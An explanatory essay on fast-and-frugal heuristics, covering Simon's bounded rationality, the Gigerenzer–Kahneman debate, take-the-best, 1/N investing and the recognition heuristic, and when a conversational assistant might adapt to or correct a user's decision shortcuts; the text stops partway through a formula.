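# Fast-and-frugal heuristics and conversational assistants: when a system should adapt to a user's shortcuts and when it should correct them

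## Two views of mental shortcuts, and what an assistant can do about them

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. People use such rules all day, including when they talk to chat assistants built on large language models. Suppose someone choosing between two dishwashers asks an assistant which one to buy, and adds that she would rather go by the brand name and skip the specifications. The assistant could go along with her, or it could set out energy ratings, noise levels and repair records that she did not ask for. Which serves her better depends on how good a guide the brand is and on what she wants from the machine. Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over how to judge rules like hers.

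What she cares about, say the number of years the machine will run without a repair, is the criterion: the unknown quantity or fact that a person is trying to judge. She cannot see it in the shop. A cue is an observable feature that she can use to infer it, and the brand is one. Cue validity is the share of cases in which a cue points to the right answer, among the cases where it distinguishes the options. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, writes it as

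v = C / (C + W)

where C counts the correct inferences and W the wrong ones. With invented numbers: a consumer magazine runs forty pairs of dishwashers until they break. In ten pairs she thinks equally well of both brands, so the cue gives no answer and those pairs drop out. In the other thirty, the brand she prefers lasts longer 21 times. The validity is 21/30, or 0.7, against 0.5 for a coin toss. That is a long way from certainty, and it may still beat whatever she would make of two pages of specifications. For headphones, or for a buyer with other favourite brands, the number would be different.

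### Simon's scissors

The modern study of such rules goes back to Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and artificial intelligence. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed an "economic man" who knows his alternatives and computes the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon explained that this requires a person to assign a definite pay-off to each possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs and, in the usual versions, assign a probability to each outcome. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or can, perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

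Simon proposed starting from the information and computing power people actually have. In one of his examples, a house seller receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before the next arrives. The seller sets an acceptable price, $15,000, and sells once an offer reaches it. Simon later called this satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best. He also tried the idea on chess. In the middle of a game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon looked only for moves that lead to clearly won positions, which left him fewer than a hundred lines to examine.

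This view, in which people choose sensibly with limited time, knowledge and computing power, is called bounded rationality. Simon later compared it to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the mind, with its capacities and limits, and the other is the environment it works in. Both are needed to explain how well people choose. A psychologist who studies only the dishwasher buyer can see that she ignores a specification sheet, but whether this leads her to a worse choice depends on the dishwasher market. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, complained that cognitive scientists, Simon included, had studied the mind and mostly neglected the environment.

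### Two yardsticks

Both later schools say they build on Simon's work. Kahneman, in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, described his collaboration with Amos Tversky as a study of the bounded rationality of intuitive beliefs and choices. They posed problems to which logic or probability theory supplies the right answer, recorded how people departed from it, and inferred the shortcut behind the departure. In their best-known problem, people read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They were asked whether she is more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. Two things can never be more probable together than one of them is alone, so Tversky and Kahneman counted the answer as an error, which they called the conjunction fallacy. They attributed it to a heuristic they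 called representativeness, in which people judge how well Linda resembles a feminist bank teller and report the resemblance as a probability.

Kahneman and Tversky's general position was milder than its reputation. In a 1973 passage that Gigerenzer (1991) quotes, they wrote that heuristics "sometimes yield reasonable judgments and sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors".

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, leads the other school. Its members specify a heuristic precisely enough for a computer to run, then compare its accuracy with that of rival methods. Todd and Gigerenzer begin with a doctor who must sort heart-attack patients into high and low risk by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. If the patient's systolic blood pressure has dropped below 91, the risk is high and the questions stop. Otherwise, a patient younger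 than 62.5 is at low risk. An older patient is at high risk if he or she has sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, and at low risk if not. The statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues, who designed this decision tree, found that it classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods did. Take-the-best, the school's most studied rule, is similar. A person using it checks cues in order of validity and decides on the first one that distinguishes the options.

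Beliefs can be consistent with one another and still be false, so the two yardsticks can give different results. Gigerenzer cites a study of 133 economists and their beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer. The coherence of an economist's beliefs had no positive correlation with their accuracy, and the most consistent of the 133 held the most false beliefs. He also relies on a literature search he did with Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig. In over 100 studies of people whose preferences run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), they found no demonstration of anyone repeatedly losing money because of it. They also found that, of more than 1,000 articles on a related inconsistency, the preference reversal, only four tested whether it did any harm. That last figure weakens the argument as much as it helps it, since researchers who don't look for harm won't find it. Gigerenzer himself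 warns against treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there is none.

### The exchange of 1996

The two schools debated each other in *Psychological Review* in 1996. Much of the dispute was about frequencies. Gigerenzer had argued that several famous errors shrink or vanish when a question asks for a count instead of the probability of a single case. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) reports that the error rate falls from about 85% to 20% or less when the question is how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement.

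Medical tests show the same effect. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that when people are asked how likely it is that someone with a positive result is ill, about half say 95%, and fewer than a quarter give the right answer, 2%. Most people neglect the base rate, which is how common the disease is. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby put the problem in counts. Of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so about one in 51 people who test positive is ill. In this form, 76% of people answered correctly.

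In passages that Collins quotes, Kahneman and Tversky answered that they themselves had discovered that counting reduces conjunction errors. In a question about a health survey, these errors had dropped from 65% to 25% when they asked for numbers of people instead of percentages. They added that the effect has limits. One group of Stanford students estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, and a separate group estimated how many were feminist bank tellers. The second group gave higher figures, so counting had not helped people who never saw the two options side by side. Gigerenzer objected that no individual student had given contradictory answers. Kahneman and Tversky replied that, by this logic, a trial that gives two drugs to two groups of patients could never show that one drug is better. Collins rightly sides with them, because the two groups' estimates cannot both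 be correct, even though different people made them.

Each side conceded some points. Gigerenzer wrote that there was "no doubt" that frequency judgments can fail, and acknowledged that Kahneman and Tversky had been first to show the effect of frequencies on conjunction errors. He also agreed with them that the goal was to explain the mental processes behind both valid and invalid judgments. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that people sometimes use base rates much more than their own early study had suggested, though generally less than probability theory requires. They also accepted that counts make a hard base-rate problem easier. In a postscript they used the word "effect" for conjunction errors, where they had once used "fallacy", and Gigerenzer thanked them for the change.

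The two sides did not settle whether the laws of probability apply to a judgment about one person. Gigerenzer held that they apply only in well-defined circumstances, and that "probable" has ordinary meanings, such as "plausible", under which the popular answer about Linda is not a mistake. The two sides also left open his charge that the heuristics are vaguely defined. If people neglect base rates, a researcher can blame representativeness; if people give base rates too much weight, the researcher can say that they anchored on them. Because the account can explain either result, it predicts neither. Collins considers this Gigerenzer's strongest argument. It also matters most for the design of an assistant, because nobody can work out when a shortcut will fail a user without knowing exactly what the shortcut is.

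### Risk, uncertainty and fit

The disease problem has a correct answer because it supplies every number. This is a situation of risk, in which a person knows all the outcomes and their probabilities, as in a lottery. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, in which a person doesn't know all of these. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian decision theory, similarly limited his own axioms of rational choice in 1954 to "small worlds", where the chooser has a complete list of what may happen and what would follow. He said this excluded chess, which has more possible games than anyone could search, and planning a picnic, where nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

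Gigerenzer equates risk with small worlds and holds that the axioms apply only there. Choosing a dishwasher, like planning the picnic, falls outside them because neither the buyer nor the assistant can list in advance everything that will determine how long the machine lasts, from the hardness of her water to a bad batch of pumps.

Under risk, someone can calculate the best answer, and a heuristic can at most match it with less effort. Under uncertainty, a person or program has to estimate from past cases how much weight each cue deserves, and those cases are few and partly shaped by chance. A rule with many adjustable weights fits the chance features of those cases along with the real pattern, and both affect its predictions. A rule with one cue or fixed weights has fewer weights to estimate, so it is less prone to this error. Gigerenzer therefore expects "less-is-more effects", in which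 a rule predicts more accurately than a rival while using only part of the rival's information. He does not expect them everywhere, because ignoring evidence can also distort a judgment so badly that the total error grows.

Ecological rationality is the degree to which a heuristic fits the environment it is used in, judged by how well it serves the person's goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of birds that eat insects. Where many insects are on plants and few are flying, a bird that picks them off leaves will eat better than one that catches them in the air, but elsewhere the advantage may reverse. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues write in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* that simple mental heuristics are therefore neither rational nor irrational in themselves.

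So whether it is sensible to buy by brand depends on the market and the buyer's goal. The rule works where a company that sells bad machines soon loses its good name, but it fails where investors buy respected old brands and put the names on whatever a contractor makes. The goal matters just as much, because a buyer who needs clean plates by Friday and hardly minds whether the machine lasts nine years or eleven gains more from a quick choice than from a slightly better one.

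Almost any mistake would have been clever in some environment, and a defender of heuristics could always look for that environment afterwards to justify the mistake. Gigerenzer guards against this by requiring researchers to state the rule formally, test it against the best competitors, and score it on cases they did not use to set it up. Claims about an assistant's users should be tested the same way.

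### What the assistant can do, and where the cue comes from

An assistant can respond to the dishwasher question in four ways. It can adapt, leaving the user's heuristic in place and shaping the answer so that the heuristic works well. Here it names the machine from the brand she trusts and checks that the model fits under her counter. It can repair the cue, keeping her rule but fixing the information it relies on. If another manufacturer bought the brand two years ago, the assistant mentions this and lets her apply her rule again. It can boost, improving her judgment while leaving the choice to her, for instance by showing her where to find repair rates and how to read them, so that she can do the same for her next fridge. Or it can correct, telling her that her rule gives the wrong answer here or recommending the other machine, perhaps because the maker has recalled hers as a fire hazard.

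Correcting requires the most knowledge, since the assistant has to be right about both the machines and her goal. Adapting requires less, but the assistant still has to judge whether the brand is a good enough cue for this purchase. If it goes along with her without grounds for that judgment, it is just being agreeable.

So far the cue, the brand's reputation, has come from outside the conversation. The assistant can report it well or badly without changing how often that company's machines outlast the others. Now suppose that she asks for a good brand and buys the first one the assistant names, or the one it praises with the least hesitation. Her rule is as simple as before, but she now relies on an assistant-supplied cue, one that the assistant produces through its wording, confidence, agreement or choice of names. The validity of such a cue depends on how the developers built and trained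 the system, so an update can change it even if the dishwashers do not change.

People learned to read cues like these from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other people and their responses are part of each person's environment, and that the readiness to imitate that makes human learning so fast also makes people somewhat credulous. An assistant becomes part of that environment, and people learn from it too. When a user chooses by brand, an assistant that adapts to her rule helps her use a fact about the market, but if her rule is to follow the assistant's own confidence, then by adapting to it the assistant makes the choice for her. She cannot always tell which is happening. If she trusts a brand because the name sounds familiar, and it sounds familiar because the assistant mentioned it last month, the cue will seem to her to be independent of the assistant.

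## When ignoring information makes a judgment more accurate

The dishwasher buyer's brand rule leaves her stuck whenever she thinks equally well of both brands. Take-the-best is a rule for going on from there. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, set it out in three steps, for a choice between two options whose cues each have a yes-or-no value:

1. Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity, the most valid first.
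2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Decision rule: infer that the option with the "yes" on that cue is higher on the criterion.

Her second cue might be a five-year guarantee, and her third whether local repairers stock the parts. If the brands tie and only one machine has the guarantee, she infers that this machine will last longer and doesn't ask about parts. She also ignores any overlap between the cues. Take-the-best ranks each cue by its validity on its own, even if the guarantee adds little once she knows the brand because long guarantees come mostly from makers with good names. If she has heard of only one of the two brands, recognition can serve as the first cue.

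Tallying uses all the cues but ignores how much they differ in importance. The buyer needs to know only which machine each cue favours, and she picks the one favoured by more cues. The equivalent for dividing money is 1/N, which puts an equal share into each of N options.

When Gigerenzer's group tested take-the-best against multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting cues, take-the-best was more accurate. Decision theorists had long assumed that people who use such rules give up accuracy to save effort. Keeney and Raiffa wrote in 1993 that rules of this kind "will rarely pass a test of reasonableness", but they did not run the test. Gigerenzer's group asked audiences at its talks to guess the result. Experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and none guessed that it would do better.

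### The contest across 20 data sets

Multiple regression finds the cue weights that best fit a set of past cases, allowing for overlap between the cues. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared it with take-the-best and tallying on 20 data sets. Each method had to judge which of two cases ranked higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate or which of two stretches of highway had more accidents. Ten of the data sets came from a regression textbook, so it is unlikely that the researchers chose them to put regression at a disadvantage. They used cross-validation, scoring each method on cases they had held back.

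*Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* compares take-the-best with regression, and Collins gives the main figures in a review of the book. On the cases used to set up the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per question, against 7.7 for regression. Tallying also used all 7.7 and, as Gigerenzer and Brighton report, predicted better than regression too.

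Take-the-best's three-point lead over regression is narrow and depends on the set-up. In the main contest, regression received only the direction of each cue, such as which school had the higher attendance. When it received the actual figures, it tied with take-the-best. In a later chapter of the same book, Bayesian networks, which model how the cues depend on one another, beat take-the-best by three points. The data sets were also small. Many had between 10 and 30 objects, and only two had more than 100.

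The "minimalist" rule works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. It scored about 65%, three points below regression, so checking the cues in a good order added about six points. A user who bases a decision on one reason therefore depends heavily on picking the right one.

Regression may have been too easy an opponent. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tested how well take-the-best could judge which of two cities has more inhabitants, compared with a neural network, two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to stored ones, and C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them when the methods were trained on up to 40% of the cities, and did worse with more. But Chater's team had scored the methods partly on the cities used for training, which rewards memorising. Henry Brighton repeated the comparison on new cities only, and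 take-the-best came out ahead at every sample size. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer report similar results for house prices, the number of species on Galápagos islands and the lifespans of mammals, with take-the-best ahead at most or all sample sizes.

### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians explain such results by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

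total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose a forecaster repeatedly fits a model to a new sample of past cases and makes a prediction each time. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the randomness in the events themselves, which no method can remove.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with an invented town whose temperature over the year follows a known polynomial of degree 3. The degree limits how many times the curve can bend. They drew samples of 30 noisy readings and fitted polynomials of many degrees to each. Polynomials of degree 1 and 2 cannot follow the true curve, so they are biased however many readings there are. A polynomial of degree 10 can follow it, so it has no bias, but it predicted worse than one of degree 2 because it also bent to fit chance warm and cold days.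 On London's real temperatures for the year 2000, the fit to the readings kept improving as the degree rose, but prediction was best at degree 4.

Each weight a regression estimates adds to its variance. Tallying's equal weights are almost certainly wrong, but they are the same for every sample, so they add bias but very little variance. Take-the-best estimates only the order of the cues.

Comparing take-the-best with a "greedy" variant isolates the effect of ignoring information. The greedy version accounts for overlap between cues: after the first cue, it recalculates the validity of each remaining cue using only the pairs still undecided. It provably fits past cases better than the original, but it predicted worse on the city question, falling to about the level of the decision trees and the other complex methods. Each new estimate is based on fewer pairs than the last, so chance has more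 influence on the order of the cues.

Ignoring information should help most when past cases are few and noisy. More cases reduce variance, but they don't reduce the bias of a rule that cannot represent the pattern. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, found that in one of the 20 data sets, take-the-best predicted house prices better than regression with 20 training cases but worse with 100.

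### When one cue outweighs the rest

Sample size determines how much a simple rule can gain. How much it can lose depends on the cues. Suppose that someone knows the true weights of four cues, that option A has only the first cue, and that option B has the other three. Take-the-best stops at the first cue and picks A. Whether a weighted sum agrees depends on the numbers:

| Weights of the four cues | Sum for A | Sum for B | Weighted sum picks | Take-the-best picks |
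|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | A | A |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 5 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | B | A |

The weights in the first row are noncompensatory, which means that the later cues together cannot outweigh an earlier one. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that take-the-best and the weighted sum always give the same answer if the weights and the validities put the cues in the same order and no weight is smaller than the sum of the weights after it. Under those conditions, a person who stops at the first cue loses nothing. With weights like those in the second row, she will be wrong whenever the later cues all favor the other option.

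Users don't know the weights, but they may have a rough idea of validities. Katsikopoulos and Martignon derived a condition on validities under which take-the-best is the best possible rule. It assumes that the cues are conditionally independent, meaning that once the right answer is fixed, one cue gives no further hint about another. Each validity v converts into odds, v / (1 − v), and each cue's odds must be greater than the product of the odds of all later cues. In the dishwasher example, the brand's validity of 0.7 gives odds of about 2.33. If two other cues favour the other machine and each has a validity of 0.6, their combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, slightly below 2.33, so she should still follow the brand. A small increase in both validities, to 0.65, raises their combined odds to about 3.45, and she should then choose the other machine, contrary to her rule.

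In practice cues overlap, which often helps a person who looks at only one. If a magazine's star rating and a shop's bestseller list both follow the brand's reputation, a buyer who checks all three learns little more than one who checks only the brand. Anja Dieckmann and Jörg Rieskamp compared take-the-best with a "confirmation rule", in which a person checks cues until two favor the same option. When the cues were highly correlated, take-the-best predicted as well as the confirmation rule or better.

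The confirmation rule instead does well when a person knows little about which cues are valid and can look them up easily. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite evidence that many people use it while a problem is new to them. An assistant makes looking things up very easy, so someone who has never bought a dishwasher may do better to ask it for two reasons than for one, as long as the second doesn't just repeat the first.

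Early work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth indicated that tallying does well when the cues together explain no more than half of the variation in the criterion, there are ten or fewer past cases per cue, and the cues are correlated.

None of these conditions guarantees that a simple rule will predict new cases more accurately than the alternatives. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues whose validities followed a noncompensatory pattern, so take-the-best had no bias. The greedy version of take-the-best still predicted better there because it also had lower variance. A designer who has checked that one cue dominates knows that a simple rule can represent the pattern, but not that it will predict better than a particular alternative with a given amount of data.

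### Dividing money equally

The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of dividing money among investments. It uses the expected return of each asset, and how the returns vary together, to find the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given risk. For his own retirement savings, he instead put half into stocks and half into bonds.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 1/N against Markowitz's method and 13 other models on seven sets of monthly returns. Each month, they estimated the models' inputs from the previous five or ten years of data, used each model to choose a portfolio, and recorded its return the following month. They compared the strategies on the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return), a risk-adjusted return, and the amount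 of trading required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that 1/N ranked first among the 15 strategies on risk-adjusted return, second on trading and fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

*1/N* (2006), an earlier draft of the study by DeMiguel and colleagues, shows how much estimation error hurt the models' performance. For ten sectors of the US stock market, Markowitz's method would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 if it had used the true averages for the whole period, twice the 0.19 of 1/N. With estimates from past data, its ratio was 0.08. The paper also gives an extreme example with two nearly identical assets, each with a true return of 8% a year. The right split is half and half, but if the investor mistakenly estimates one return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money into that asset, funded by a 535% short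 position in the other.

DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 with 50. Gigerenzer has popularised the second figure as "about five hundred years". Collins followed up the academic debate in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* and found it "messy". Kritzman, Page and Turkington objected in 2010 that the optimising models had failed because DeMiguel and colleagues had used only short stretches of history. In February 2009, the preceding 60 months implied a return of −5.66% on US stocks and about 3% on bonds, which no sensible investor would have expected to continue. With longer histories, or even with invented but plausible returns, their optimised portfolios beat 1/N. Other researchers replied that many such wins come from trying strategy after strategy on the same historical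 data. Collins, who had often told the Markowitz story himself, gave up the 500-year claim but concluded that nobody had clearly shown the complex methods to be better. That seems a fair reading. DeMiguel and colleagues had used 1/N as a benchmark and never recommended it.

The rule also leaves open what to count as N. An investor who can choose from two bond funds and three stock funds puts 40% into bonds if she counts funds, and 50% if she counts types of asset. If she asks an assistant for some good funds and divides her savings equally among the ones it lists, her portfolio depends largely on which funds it listed. With the same rule, she would take a good deal more risk if the assistant listed four stock funds and one bond fund than if it listed three stock funds and two bond funds.

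Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain why 1/N is so hard to beat. They prove that it becomes optimal as the number of assets, N, grows, if one common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks cancel out across assets. They also find that when N is small, combining 1/N with the estimated portfolio can beat 1/N alone.

### Using all the information, with restraint

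Parpart and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about take-the-best and tallying. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights w that minimise

(squared error on past cases) + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term penalizes large weights, and θ sets how strongly. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, meaning an expectation held before seeing the data, that the weights are close to zero. A larger θ means a stronger prior.

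The first model assumes that the forecaster already knows the direction of each cue. As its prior grows stronger without limit, all the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them approach one. A choice between two options depends only on these ratios, so the model ends up counting cues, which is tallying. In a second model, the prior suppresses only the information about overlap between cues. If this prior is pushed to its limit and the model follows the single strongest cue, it becomes take-the-best. Both heuristics are thus Bayesian models with priors so strong that no amount of data can change certain assumptions.

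Parpart and colleagues ran their models on the 20 data sets of the 1999 contest. In every one, the best predictions came from a prior of intermediate strength, which used all the information but gave it less weight than ordinary regression does. When all the models were given the directions of the cues beforehand, ordinary regression beat tallying, which is just as damaging to the heuristics. Much of regression's earlier error on small samples had come from getting directions wrong, for instance when a few odd cases made good attendance appear to raise the dropout rate.

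Parpart and colleagues' results contradict the strong version of "less is more", that throwing information away yields the best possible judgment. They are consistent with a weaker version, that a rule that ignores information can beat a method that fits few and noisy data too closely. Gigerenzer and Brighton would probably not object, since they list ridge regression among their own examples of biased methods that predict well. Parpart and colleagues show that a good intermediate strength of bias exists for each data set, but in practice a forecaster has to find it using the same few cases available for making the forecast.

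The buyer at home's realistic alternative to her brand rule was to read two specification sheets and give too much weight to whatever caught her eye, not to run a well-tuned ridge regression. An assistant that can write and run statistical code makes the regression a realistic option too, if it has the data. *Robust priors for regularized regression*, which builds on the Bayesian result, describes a procedure that would suit such an assistant. The procedure first fits tallying or take-the-best to the data, then penalises a regression for moving away from the heuristic's weights. An assistant could treat a user's rule in the same way, starting from her answer and departing from it only as far as the evidence requires.

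### An adviser with vast data

Simple rules may still be useful to an assistant trained on more text about dishwashers than any buyer could read in a lifetime. These rules are accurate when samples are small, and variance depends on the number of relevant cases, which can be small even when there is a lot of text. For example, nobody has a record of how a dishwasher that went on sale this spring runs in its ninth year, even if it received ten thousand reviews in its first month.

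Gigerenzer's school holds that complex algorithms work well in stable situations, and that simple heuristics tend to work well where the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) call this the unstable-world principle in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. They give chess, Go and face recognition as examples of stable situations, and policing, sports and business as examples of unstable ones. They wrote before chat assistants were in wide use, so their examples don't show what current systems can do. But the principle is about the world a system has to predict, so it applies to newer models as much as to older ones.

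One test case is Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the current week's share of US doctor visits that were related to flu. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. In its first test, on data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. The model then missed the swine flu outbreak in the summer of 2009, a season when flu is normally rare. The engineers expanded it to about 160 variables, but it still overestimated flu-related visits in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Google shut it down in 2015.

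Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses one number. The rule predicts that this week's share of doctor visits that are flu-related will equal the share in the most recent official report. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Because the official figures are later revised, the team also ran the test with the figures as first released. The average error was then 0.27 points for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

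The result is solid, but it is weaker evidence for simplicity than it seems, because what helped was a recent, direct measurement. The rule used last week's official figure for the quantity to be predicted, while Google had only indirect signs of it, and curious people who had seen a news report also searched for flu. A regression with two parameters on the same number did as well as the rule, and slightly better on the first-released figures (0.24). An equally simple rule, which copies the figure from the same time a year earlier, was off by 0.73, almost twice as much as Google's model. Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, likewise warns against confusing simplicity with adaptability, and sees a role for big-data models in forecasting.

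In their reply to Castle and other commentators, Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that each kind of model performs better in some situations. They also distinguish out-of-sample from out-of-population testing, which matters for assistants. In out-of-sample testing, researchers draw the training and test cases from the same population. In out-of-population testing, the test cases come from a different population, such as next year or another country, where events may have no precedent in the training data. Good out-of-sample scores do not carry over to out-of-population tests.

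The unstable-world principle is hard to act on because someone has to judge beforehand whether a situation is stable. Past accuracy is a poor sign of stability, as the correlation of 0.97 in 2008 shows. An assistant can look for more direct signs, such as whether the brand has changed owners or moved its factory. It can also search for the latest repair figures and rely on those, so even an adviser with vast data can use a one-number rule.

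### One-reason judgments an assistant can leave alone

Suppose a shop manager asks an assistant to write to her active customers and says she counts anyone who has bought nothing for nine months as lost. The assistant can use her rule without offering to build a statistical model of each customer's buying habits. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe a study in which Wübben and von Wangenheim tested this rule against a standard model of that kind. The rule misclassified 23% of an airline's customers, against 27% for the model, and 17% of a clothing firm's, against 25%. The two tied at an online CD retailer. But the managers who used a nine-month cutoff worked at the airline and the clothing firm, so if the shop sells mattresses, which people buy rarely, the assistant should ask where the number came from.

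Her rule uses the cue that bears most directly on the question, and customers' habits change. An assistant has good reason to leave a one-reason judgment alone when the user's cue is clearly stronger than the others or the others mostly repeat it, and when there are few comparable cases to learn better weights from. It needs less justification when the stakes are low. A three-point advantage for either method means three more correct choices in a hundred, which matters more in a hospital than in a kitchen shop. When the choice depends on taste, there may be no criterion to predict, and these tests of accuracy do not apply.

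The assistant has little reason to go along with the user when several independent cues of similar strength point the other way, as with the weights 5, 4, 3 and 2, or when a large and relevant record exists. If a consumer organisation has followed 50,000 dishwashers for ten years and the models have hardly changed, the assistant should give her the failure rates, because a method that uses the whole record will probably predict better than her brand rule.

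Many users will have a sensible rule but check cues in a poor order. In the studies, take-the-best learns its cue order from data, but a buyer may have taken hers from an advertisement. The results for the minimalist heuristic, which checks cues in random order, suggest how much accuracy a poor order can lose. An assistant that knows which cue predicts best can tell her in one sentence. It can also tell her about rare but decisive facts, such as a safety recall, which belongs at the top of her list, above the brand. Once she knows about the recall, she can still decide on one reason.

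## Choosing the name one recognises

Recognition can serve as the first cue in take-the-best, but a buyer can also rely on it alone. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this the recognition heuristic in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002). Someone using it who recognises only one of two objects infers that the recognised one is higher on the criterion. For example, a buyer who has heard of only one of two dishwasher brands expects that brand's machine to last longer.

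The rule treats recognition as all or nothing, so having only seen a brand's name on a van counts as much as knowing the brand well. The rule works only when she recognises one brand and not the other. If she has heard of both or neither, she has to decide in another way, perhaps by recalling further facts or by noticing which name comes to mind faster.

### How a name comes to carry information

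The buyer has never seen a manufacturer's failure records, but she may be able to infer something about them from the names she recognises. Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain this with the idea of a mediator, which is something in the environment, such as a newspaper, that reflects the quantity being judged and determines which names people learn. Their example is the wealth of universities, which is often confidential. If newspapers write more about rich universities, and readers learn the names they see in print, a reader who has heard of only one of two universities can guess that it is the richer one.

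They measured each link in this chain for cities. For the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, they counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each city between 1985 and 1997, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. They did the same for American cities, using the German weekly *Die Zeit* and 30 students in Salzburg.

| Correlation between | German cities, *Chicago Tribune* | American cities, *Die Zeit* |
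|---|---|---|
| Population and newspaper mentions (ecological correlation) | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Newspaper mentions and recognition (surrogate correlation) | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Population and recognition | 0.60 | 0.66 |

In both cases, recognition followed newspaper coverage more closely than population. Essen and Dortmund are large but seldom appeared in the paper, and their recognition rates were low. So anyone who can influence the mediator can change which names people recognise without changing the criterion. Goldstein and Gigerenzer give the example of Benetton, which advertised with shocking pictures, such as one of a dying AIDS patient, instead of pictures of its clothes. The man behind the campaign reported that it made Benetton one of the five best-recognised brand names in the world.

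Recognition validity is the cue validity of recognition, counted over the pairs in which a person recognises only one object:

a = R / (R + W)

R is the number of right inferences and W the number of wrong ones. Among 20 residents of Berlin, recognition validity averaged 0.95 for the populations of the ten largest Indian cities, 0.85 for the heights of mountains and 0.68 for the size of US banks. Pohl (2011) points out in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making* that validity within a domain changes if a researcher tests the 40 largest cities instead of the 20 largest, or asks experts instead of laypeople.

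Recognition can be a good guide even where researchers expect it to fail. Serwe and Frings thought it would predict tennis results badly, because players' success changes faster than their fame and players are best known in their own countries. They ranked the players at Wimbledon in 2004 by how many German amateur players had heard of them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) report in *The recognition heuristic* that the better-known player won 72% of the matches, while the official rankings and the tournament's seedings picked the winner in 66% to 69%. A second team found much the same the following year.

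### When knowing fewer names helps

Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked a small group of Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, and so did all of the Germans. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. The Americans knew both names, so they could not use the rule of choosing the one they recognised. In 2009 a BBC radio programme asked its listeners a similar question about Detroit and Milwaukee. In London 82% correctly chose Detroit, compared with 65% in New York.

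A single pair of cities proves little, since a researcher can pick one that suits the theory. Ayton and Önkal used all 32 matches in one round of an English football cup. Fifty Turkish students, who knew very little about English football, predicted 63% of the results correctly, and 54 British students predicted 66%. The Turkish students chose the familiar team in 627 of the 662 cases where the other team was completely unfamiliar to them.

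How much a person gains from partial ignorance depends on how many names she knows. Suppose that she recognises n of N objects and has to judge every possible pair. When she recognises one of the two, she follows the heuristic and is right with probability a. When she recognises neither, she guesses. When she recognises both, she uses whatever else she knows and is right with probability b, the knowledge validity. Her overall accuracy is

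f(n) = [2n(N − n)a + (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)b] / [N(N − 1)]

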